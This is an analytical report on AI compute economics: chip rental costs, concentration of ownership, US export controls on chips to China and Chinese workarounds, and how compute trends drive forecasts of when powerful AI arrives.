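Suppose two developers each sign a three-year contract for H100s at $2.95 an hour per chip. The larger one keeps its chips busy 90% of the time by moving them between training, experiments and customers, so it pays $3.28 per useful hour. The smaller one, a start-up, trains in bursts and uses its chips 60% of the time, so it pays $4.92, or 50% more. Suppose the operator renting out the chips also wants a year's rent in advance from the start-up, in case it fails. If the start-up's investors expect a 20% annual return, paying early raises its cost by about another 10%, to $5.40.

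Waiting for chips also puts a developer at a disadvantage. If the cost of a fixed capability falls 4.47-fold a year, it halves in under six months. A developer that gets its chips six months late may pay the planned price for its training run, but by the time the run finishes, a rival can match the result for less than half that price.

Small buyers aren't always worse off. According to Musk, small blocks of chips were getting cheaper in November 2026, while large, well-connected blocks were getting more expensive. A company that wanted a few hundred chips to run an existing model could find a bargain. Small companies are at the greatest disadvantage when they need a large block, as they would to train a frontier model.

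### Who owns AI compute

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* examined the ownership and location of a sample of 470 AI systems, each of which, when it started operating, had at least 1% of the speed of the leading AI supercomputer. In March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the sample's total speed and China about 15%. Companies owned about 80%, up from less than 40% in 2019, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%.

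The sample contains only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, and its coverage is uneven, with about half of Meta's systems and none of Apple's. China's share appeared to reach 40% in early 2022, but this may reflect missing data rather than a real peak. The shift to private ownership is more certain, because companies publish less about their systems than governments do, so the true private share may be higher than the sample shows.

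The size of the US lead over China depends on the numerical precision at which computing speed is measured. At 16-bit precision, the United States had about five times as much computing speed as China. In H100 equivalents, which the study bases on 8-bit speed for chips that support it, the United States had nearly eight times as much, with 850,000 to China's 110,000.

Using newer data on individual chips instead of whole systems, Epoch AI found that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rented abroad.

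The companies that own the most chips aren't always the ones that use them to build frontier models. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025.

| Developer | Compute used (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
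| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, roughly 30% of the world total. That total was about 20 million, since Google's 5 million made up a quarter of it. The developers' share of working chips was probably higher, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips when the vendor delivers them, which can be months before they start running. Much of the computing power the five developers don't use serves other cloud customers or runs products such as search and advertising.

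### Universities and public laboratories

The fastest known public AI supercomputer in early 2025 was El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. It was 22% as fast as xAI's Colossus, and it is used mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. Between 2019 and 2025, the speed of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year, while the speed of the leading public systems grew 1.9-fold. At those rates, the ratio between them doubles about every two years.

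Universities can also rent chips. At the H100 price of $2.95 an hour in late November 2026, a $1 million grant buys about 340,000 chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, those hours provide 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP, more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 but only about a thousandth of what xAI used for Grok 4. At the October 2025 contract price of $1.70, the same grant would have bought about 590,000 hours. A university with a fixed dollar budget could buy about 40% less computing than a year earlier, though the two prices come from different measures.

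A grant of this size is enough to study how existing open-weight models behave, which needs far less compute than training a frontier model. It can't pay for an independent test of a claim about training at the largest scale.

### What US export controls allow

The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so Chinese developers face a deliberate shortage on top of the general one. In January 2026 the government relaxed the rules for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, but not for the faster Blackwell and Rubin chips, according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*. Exporters could apply for a licence for each sale. Total shipments couldn't exceed half of what the seller supplied to US customers, and a third party had to test the chips in the United States first.

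Few of those chips seem to have reached Chinese data centres. Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to Chinese customers in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not yet let them in. It wants companies to buy domestic chips.

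Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers. BIS, the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, issued a rule in November to close this route (BIS, 2026). It also maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals, which surprised many of the companies involved.

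The new BIS rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (speed multiplied by bit length), or roughly 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

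| Route for a Chinese developer | US rule in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buy Blackwell or Rubin chips for use in China | Not among the chips approved for sale |
| Buy H200s for use in China | Licence for each sale, though Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Rent up to about 760 H100s' worth from a foreign data centre | Below the threshold of the new rule |
| Rent more from a foreign data centre | Supplying the chips needs a licence; existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get one |
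| Rent chips abroad only to recommend content | Exempt |
| Rent from a data centre in the United States | Not covered by the new rule |

Shipping advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now also requires a licence, with an exception for qualifying US companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, where the exception covers transactions among preapproved entities. ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify the position of data centres in the United States.

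### How large is the Chinese compute gap?

Estimates of the gap vary with what they count. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts US computing power at roughly 16 times China's, while Parrack estimated nine times. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) compares chips installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, and gives a gap of six to seven times in 2027 if the United States doesn't enforce strict controls. Rented and smuggled chips explain much of the difference between estimates, because counting only the chips that Chinese companies officially own makes the gap look far larger.

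ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about a fifth of their compute abroad. Among clusters large enough to train frontier models, the share is a third, or about 1.2 million H100 equivalents, as much as Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks and links to Chinese tenants. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rentals supply nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

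Chinese developers would probably have less compute than American ones even without export controls, because they spend less. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, about nine times as much per company per year as Alibaba.

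### Delays and workarounds

Chinese developers were short of chips before the November rule. *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* (Hindustan Times) reports that engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba saw research slow repeatedly over the previous year, partly for lack of compute. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions soon after it released its Kimi K3 model in July. In mid-November DeepSeek limited the length of documents its chatbot would read to free up chips for training.

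Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. A source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* partly blamed American companies' safeguards against distillation and thought the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, also expects delays in training the company's next models.

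Most of these delays are forecasts, and the rule is too recent to have caused the earlier ones. The clearest evidence so far is that a lack of compute made Chinese developers ration customers' access and slow some research, and that safeguards against distillation delayed at least one model.

Chinese developers have reduced the effect of the controls in several ways. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. An analysis cited by ChinaTalk found signs that four Chinese laboratories used Blackwell chips for six leading models. The laboratories could only have rented or smuggled those chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 100,000 A100s and H100s into China in 2024. Since the November rule, Moonshot has looked for chips to rent in Europe.

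Efficiency helps too. Z.ai says a new design lets its GLM-5.4 model, with 750 billion weights, match models with two to three trillion. 80,000 Hours estimates that the best Chinese models are about six and a half months behind American ones. If a leader's effective compute grows 16-fold a year, as estimated earlier, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute should be about a year behind. Chinese developers have therefore made up nearly half of the expected delay, probably through some mix of distillation, better methods and concentrating their chips on a few models. This comparison is rough because it applies a national compute ratio to individual companies.

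Domestic chips can replace only a small part of what Chinese developers would lose. Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest chips in 2026. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei's output would provide 1% to 2% as much computing capacity as US production that year. Memory is another obstacle. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT has begun making an older generation of high-bandwidth memory, but only a fifth of what it makes is usable. DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips. If it succeeds, that will be the best evidence yet that Chinese hardware can support a very large training run.

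### Do the controls work?

Supporters of export controls don't expect them to stop every impressive Chinese model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that controls affect a whole AI industry more than any single training run. A government or large company can usually gather enough chips for one run, but that leaves fewer for experiments and customers. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's limits on users fit this argument. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that restrictions on chipmaking equipment limit both the quality and the quantity of the chips China can make itself.

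Limiting the number of chips China can get probably matters more than denying it the newest ones. The Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese laboratories with access to H200s could match American training clusters at about 50% extra cost, which a rich company or a government subsidy could cover. But if the total number of chips is limited, a Chinese developer can get more by paying more only if someone else in China gets fewer.

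Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that export controls push China to develop its own chips and that the United States should instead keep China dependent on American ones. Zhang Yi, founder of the research firm iiMedia, told AFP that the restrictions could speed up the use of domestic chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Supporters of the controls reply that the Chinese government had already decided to become self-sufficient, and its reluctance to allow imports of Nvidia's H200 chips suggests they are right.

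Rhodium Group's scenarios allow a test of Huang's argument. The table shows how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms in 2030.

| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Sell access through US cloud companies | 5 | 3 |
| Enforce strict controls | 17 | 5 |

If strict controls caused Chinese chip production to grow quickly when it would otherwise have grown slowly, the US advantage in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. But strict controls would give the United States a larger lead before then, about twelvefold instead of sevenfold in 2027. So in these scenarios, Huang's argument doesn't show that controls reduce the US lead before 2030. It is stronger for later years, when China would no longer depend on American chips and the United States would have lost its leverage.

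All of this depends on enforcement. In ChinaTalk's model, every 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops would delay Chinese frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. A six-month delay would therefore require stopping about half of the rented compute. The exemption for recommending content could become a large loophole, since ByteDance probably rents much of the capacity in Johor. Intermediaries are another problem. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, over suspected diversion to China.

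The controls also concentrate China's compute in its largest technology companies. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance reportedly have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips and get the best domestic chips first. Smaller developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai have neither advantage, and they need frequent new models to attract investors.

### How long the concentration lasts

Falling costs work against concentration. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the best open-weight model in tests of cybersecurity skill in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, which performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The leading companies therefore had a given level of this skill to themselves for only about half a year.

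An organization can have access to a capability but lack the chips to use it widely. A model with three trillion 8-bit weights needs at least 38 H100s to fit in memory. Renting them at $2.95 an hour each costs about $1 million a year. Many companies and some universities could afford that, but only the owners of very large fleets of chips could run a million copies.

The half-year delay could also grow. Many of the best open-weight models come from the Chinese laboratories that the November rule affects most. If a laboratory releases a major model every 12 months instead of every six, its newest model is on average six months old instead of three, which adds three months to the delay for its users. The delay would grow further if laboratories stopped publishing their weights or American companies blocked distillation more effectively.

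Concentration would last longest if strong models greatly sped up their owner's research. Suppose a leader is six months ahead when its new model doubles the speed of its research. Six months later the follower matches that model, but the leader has by then made as much progress as it used to make in 12 months, so the gap in capability has doubled. If the follower's research now doubles in speed too, it still reaches each new level six months after the leader.

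The delay grows if the follower's research speeds up less than the leader's, which is likely when the follower has fewer chips, because automated researchers and their experiments both need chips. With research only 1.5 times as fast as before, the follower would be eight months behind at that point and a year behind 12 months later. Rhodium Group describes the main dispute over export controls in similar terms. Anthropic and its allies expect AI that builds its own successors to give the leader a decisive advantage, while Huang and others expect more ordinary progress.

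A leader that sells access to its best model weakens this advantage, because competitors can use the model in their own research. A shortage of chips gives the leader a commercial reason to keep the model for its own staff, which preserves the advantage.

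## How compute costs enter forecasts of powerful AI

Many forecasters predict when powerful AI will arrive by estimating how much computing it will need, extending the trend in the price of computing, and finding the year when someone can afford enough. That year depends on who has to pay, since the richest developer may be able to build a system years before most people can afford to use it.

### Moravec's thousand-dollar brain

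In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina's. A robot vision program needs about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to detect edges and motion as well as a retina does. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put its power at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

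The best supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of that, and Moravec expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But he thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available for much less. He argued that machines with human abilities would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

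The date depends heavily on how fast prices fall. A researcher's computer ran at about 500 MIPS in 1998, so reaching 100 million MIPS at the same price takes between 17 and 18 doublings. Moravec thought computers were then doubling in speed every 12 months, which gives 2016. The 18-month doubling time of the 1980s gives 2024, and the two-year doubling time of earlier decades gives 2033.

Moravec's hardware forecast held up well. The $1,000 gaming card that Jones considered in 2020 could in theory do about 10^14 operations a second, which matches his figure if one operation counts as one instruction. But nobody knew how to write a human-level program for it.

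In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) had questioned this step from hardware to software. Moravec's examples of progress came from fields such as chess, vision and speech, where researchers already believed that computing speed held them back. Many other researchers had deliberately chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew. If they were right, faster computers wouldn't bring progress on those problems. Moravec replied that human-level AI would need terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as computing power, and he hoped a commercial robot industry would gradually supply that knowledge. In the same exchange, Sandberg estimated that matching the brain might take 100 times as much computing as Moravec thought, which would add 7 to 13 years to the dates above.

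Developers later gave programs much of that knowledge by training them on text, which takes far more computing than running them afterward. Moravec did expect factories to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own. A computer 1,000 times as powerful as his estimate for the brain would do about 9 × 10^23 operations in 100 days. Training GPT-3 took just over a third as many operations, and training Grok 4 took more than 500 times as many.

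The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg also pioneered this kind of forecast, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). In their argument about timing, Shulman and Sandberg considered the case in which the software arrives long after the hardware.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors made training the central cost. She asked when someone would be able and willing to train a "transformative" model, one with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. In her model, that happens when:

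dollars spent × operations per dollar ≥ operations needed with 2020 methods / gain from better methods

Most of the report estimates the number of operations needed. Cotra took the brain's computing power to be about 10^15 FLOP/s and multiplied that by ten because engineers would probably design a less efficient system than evolution did. A network of that size would have roughly 3 × 10^14 weights and need about 10^13 pieces of training data. If each piece takes one second of the model's activity, training takes about 10^29 operations. But a model learning to do long projects may have to act for hours or years before it gets feedback on whether it succeeded. Cotra therefore considered times from one second to about 30 years per piece of data, which multiply the total by up to a billion.

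Cotra also considered other anchors. A human brain does about 10^24 operations in 32 years of life, and all the animal brains in evolutionary history did about 10^41. She gave most of the weight to the cases between these extremes.

She assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years and that better methods would halve the compute needed every two to three years. She also assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would then double every two years until it approached 1% of the richest country's GDP. Her median date was in the early 2050s, and she considered medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible.

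### Davidson's compute-centric model

Open Philanthropy published Tom Davidson's extension of this model in 2023. He used the same estimates of the compute needed to train AGI but allowed AI to speed up its own development:

effective compute in the largest run = quality of methods × operations per dollar × dollars spent

In Cotra's model, the price of computing follows a fixed trend. In Davidson's model, the price falls faster when companies invest more in chip research, and faster still when AI does part of that research. This and other changes moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

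Davidson mainly asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them. He guessed that the second system would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, though he thought anything from tenfold to 100-million-fold was plausible. If effective compute grows about threefold a year, a simple calculation gives eight years. Modeling investment in more detail lengthens this to 12 years, and including AI's help with research shortens it to five. After he allowed for uncertainty in all the inputs, the median was three years, with a tenth of the simulations below ten months and a tenth above 12 years.

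A training overhang produces some of the fastest results. If AGI turns out to be fairly easy, the largest training run will still use only a small share of the world's chips when AI begins to automate many tasks. Developers can then scale up training quickly by using a larger share, without waiting for new chips. The share used by the largest run is still small. At 40% utilisation, all the AI chips that existed at the end of 2025 could have completed Grok 4's training run in about 17 hours, if anyone could have linked them together.

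### What the forecasts got wrong

The table compares Cotra's assumptions with the estimates in earlier sections.

| Quantity | Cotra's assumption | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | Grows 32% a year | 32% over the long run, 49% since 2023 |
| Most expensive run in 2025 | $1 billion | About $500 million |
| Length of the largest runs | No growth | 20% to 40% longer each year |
| Yearly fall in compute needed | 1.3- to 1.4-fold | About threefold, with wide uncertainty |

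Cotra was right about the price trend for compute, and her spending forecast was too high by a factor of two, or less than a year of spending growth. Her largest error was in forecasting algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces this error to her main source, a study of six image-recognition models. The study found that the compute needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly measure and optimise the compute needed to train a system that doesn't exist yet. She had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

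According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which puts newer data into Davidson's model, gives a forecast of 2.5-fold and actual growth of about 12-fold. The forecasts may differ because the growth rate in Davidson's model changes over time. In his simple calculation, growth starts at fivefold a year and slows to 2.5-fold once developers can't take a larger share of the world's chips. Both figures for actual growth come from Epoch AI's data, so they aren't independent.

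A rough calculation shows how much the forecast date depends on the growth rate. Davidson's median estimate was that training AGI with 2020 methods would take 10^36 operations. Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 in 2025. If methods improved threefold a year over the five years between, that is equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^29 operations with 2020 methods, and AGI would take about eight million times more. Developers would close that gap at the end of 2042 with 2.5-fold growth a year, or in early 2032 with 10.7-fold growth, even without any speed-up from AI. Davidson's full model gives 2030 with the corrected inputs, according to Astral Codex Ten.

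Faster growth also makes the biological estimates less important. If the compute needed is ten times higher than expected, the forecast date is two and a half years later at 2.5-fold annual growth, but less than one year later at 10.7-fold.

The corrected dates depend on the threefold rate of algorithmic progress, which is uncertain. If much of that progress depends on scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, it would have been smaller without the growth in compute.

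### How much each assumption matters

Suppose a milestone needs 1,000 times more effective compute than today's largest training run. If operations per dollar grow by a factor h each year, spending by s and the efficiency of algorithms by a, the time to reach it is:

years = ln 1,000 / (ln h + ln s + ln a)

If compute per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year, spending by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by 3, effective compute grows about 11-fold a year and reaches the milestone in 2.9 years. If spending stays flat, it takes 4.6 years. If compute per dollar also stays flat, it takes 6.3 years.

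Varying the hardware trend within its plausible range changes the forecast least. Using the long-run rate of 32% instead of 49% adds about two months. Hardware improvement alone would take 17 years to produce the thousandfold gain, which is why forecasts based only on the price of computing tend to give distant dates.

A one-off price rise matters even less than a slower trend. If a developer had to rent all its computing at the late November 2026 price of $2.95 per H100-hour, instead of the October 2025 price of $1.70, the same budget would buy about 42% less. Growth at the 11-fold rate would offset that loss in less than three months.

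### Can algorithms improve without more compute?

The 6.3-year figure assumes that algorithms keep improving threefold a year while developers can't afford any more computing than before. But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also use chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what happens if experiments are the bottleneck. They assume:

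growth of A per year ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of algorithms, and E is the compute spent on experiments. λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. An estimate for OpenAI puts λ/β at about 0.95, so algorithmic efficiency grows almost as fast as experimental compute.

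Cheaper computing therefore counts almost twice, because it makes both larger training runs and more experiments affordable. The table applies this to the thousandfold milestone.

| Case | Algorithms improve threefold regardless | Algorithms follow compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware 1.49, spending 2.5 | 2.9 years | 2.7 years |
| Spending growth slows to 1.5 | 3.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Flat spending | 4.6 years | 8.9 years |
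| Flat spending and hardware prices | 6.3 years | Progress slows towards zero |

The last column assumes that algorithms slow down immediately. A gradual slowdown would shorten the 8.9 years by perhaps a year.

Progress in the last case is faster if researchers matter as well as experiments. Whitfill and colleagues also consider a version in which people account for about two-thirds of the research input. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 60% a year while compute stayed flat, algorithms would eventually improve about 35% a year, and a thousandfold gain would take roughly 20 years. That is still more than three times the 6.3 years in the simple calculation.

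The team applied its main model to time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. The time horizon for 50% reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the model, halving compute growth also halves the growth of time horizons on a log scale. When the model includes staff, the reduction is 45%.

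OpenAI projected at the time that its compute would grow more slowly from about 2028. On that path, agents would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. They would reach 80% reliability seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown.

Direct evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families whose developers used nearly the same methods for every size. Time horizons rose with training compute at a similar rate in both, but the gains levelled off slightly for the largest models. If that continues, a slowdown in compute would cause longer delays. The model also rules out an explosion in capability through software alone, which is central to the shortest forecasts of late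 2026.

### The November 2026 update

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, also uses effective compute. Its model sets the amount needed to reach an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. The group first estimated that amount from time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

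Forecasts of powerful AI moved earlier during 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August update changed little. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. A company with such a system would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

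Their most important new evidence was a METR report on the speed of research at Anthropic. METR estimated that AI progress there was about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of an effect that large by November had been less than 4%.

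In the thousandfold example, making progress 1.7 times as fast cuts the time to the milestone from 2.9 years to 1.7. If compute grew as before, this would require algorithms to improve about 16-fold a year instead of threefold. If algorithms kept improving at that rate with no growth in compute, the milestone would take 2.5 years, still less than the original 2.9. In that case, a chip shortage would do little to delay the first superhuman researcher.

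So the November forecast could move to an earlier date during a chip shortage because its main evidence was faster research. Anthropic also kept adding chips. Epoch AI reported that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If a developer's spending grows fourfold in a year while the price of computing rises 50%, the developer can still buy about 2.7 times as much computing.

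The evidence for the acceleration is hard to check. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data from their report to protect its research. METR measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, and AI may improve faster on these than in other abilities. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much". Cotra, who now works at METR, has called for much more and better evidence.

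In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. Lifland and colleagues' forecasts from simpler methods also vary, from July 2027 to mid-2028.

Critics of Whitfill's model disagree with it about whether AI researchers can replace experiments. If AI mainly writes code faster, researchers will soon have more ideas than they have chips to test, and the acceleration will level off. If it also chooses better experiments, each chip will contribute more to progress. METR's estimate suggests that AI labour already helps despite the shortage of chips, but one company's progress over a few months isn't enough evidence to tell how far the effect will go.

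### Will compute keep growing?

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives two reasons to expect slower growth in compute. When a project costs hundreds of billions of dollars and its returns are uncertain, investors will prefer to build part of it, see how much customers pay, and then decide whether to continue. Larger projects also take longer to build, so each round takes more time than the last.

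Investors became more cautious in the autumn of 2026. The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check* reported that an index of chip companies' shares fell 14% in the month to 23 October, while CoreWeave, the largest listed specialist in AI cloud computing, lost more than 38%. The four biggest cloud companies had issued $194 billion of bonds in the first half of the year, up from $17 billion in all of 2024. Trading in insurance against default by seven AI-linked companies more than quadrupled between July and September. These companies owe fixed interest and lease payments, so some could get into trouble even if AI spending merely stops accelerating.

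In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) cite an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 but earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. They blame this gap for most of the November crash in AI shares, which others attributed to the US midterm elections.

Voters are a separate obstacle. In November they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and by one estimate, 41% of planned US capacity is in states that support a pause on construction. The Business Times reported that local opposition had already blocked or delayed about $200 billion of projects in the first half of the year. Companies can move some projects to other states or countries, but a new site needs its own power connection and permits.

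The best evidence against a financing limit is Epoch AI's study of how Anthropic paid for new capacity. Anthropic announced a $50 billion programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors then committed $34.5 billion to buy Google TPUs for the company and another $15.2 billion to build five data centres. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google backed the data centres in a similar way. Investors also lent $4.5 billion for the chips without Broadcom's promise, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the debt Broadcom backed.

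That difference in interest has little effect on the price of computing. For the H100 in the earlier cost example, paying 2.75 percentage points more would add about six cents to the hourly cost of $1.30. Tighter lending would slow AI mainly if lenders refused to finance new projects at all, or if suppliers such as Broadcom and Google could no longer guarantee them.

The study dates from August, before the worst of the sell-off, and Anthropic was one of the most attractive borrowers. But Anthropic still raised about $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, enough to pay for about two years of compute at its third-quarter rate. Smaller cloud companies may find it much harder to borrow.

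Even if credit stays available, the leading developers' spending can't grow at its recent pace for long. Anthropic spends about $40 billion a year on compute and OpenAI about $50 billion. If Anthropic's spending continued to grow fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, together they would spend almost $1.1 trillion a year by late 2028. By comparison, the four biggest cloud companies expect to invest close to $1 trillion in 2027 to serve all their customers and run their own products. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, increasing chip production much faster would require dramatic economic changes. Developers could still take chips from other users, but only until they have most of the chips.

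A slowdown around 2028 is therefore likely even without a financial crisis, but it would come too late to delay near milestones much. If spending growth fell from 2.5-fold to 1.5-fold after two years, the thousandfold milestone would arrive three to five months later, and a millionfold milestone one to two years later. An abrupt fall in investment in 2027 would matter more, though existing orders would soften it at first.

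### First existence and wide use

Moravec's exchange with Hanson includes a simple model in which powerful AI is possible years before it is affordable. In the model, $100,000 a year initially buys 100 MIPS of computing power, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. A few researchers who each have $10 million a year for computing could have enough power by year 14. But few uses would justify that cost, and the same system wouldn't cost $100,000 a year until year 20.

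If the price halved every two years instead, the first system would arrive around year 27 and the affordable one around year 40. The slower price trend delays the first system by 13 years and wide use by 20. It delays wide use more because it lengthens both the wait for the first system and the wait for its cost to fall.

Current developers are in a similar position. If rents rose from $1.70 to $2.95, a $500 million training run would cost about $370 million more. The increase is less than 1% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2026, and a leading developer can easily pay it for a run it considers important. But higher rents also raise the cost of every task it runs for customers, which makes some tasks no longer worth doing. In 2026 Anthropic limited access to Fable while its spending on research compute kept growing.

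How soon powerful AI is widely used depends on the number of chips as well as their price. Suppose wide use requires 40 times as many copies as the first developer can run. If the chip stock grows 2.6-fold a year and the compute needed per copy falls by two-thirds a year, wide use comes about 22 months after the first system. If the chip stock stops growing, it comes after about 40 months. Votes against data centres could therefore delay wide use by more than a year while hardly changing the date of the first system.

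Davidson partly accounts for this. In his model, AI can "readily automate" a task only if there are enough chips to replace everyone who does it, and companies would find it profitable and could make the changes within a year. But the model leaves out most delays between developing a system and deploying it. However cheap chips became, companies would still have to reorganise their work, and in fields such as medicine they might need regulators' approval.
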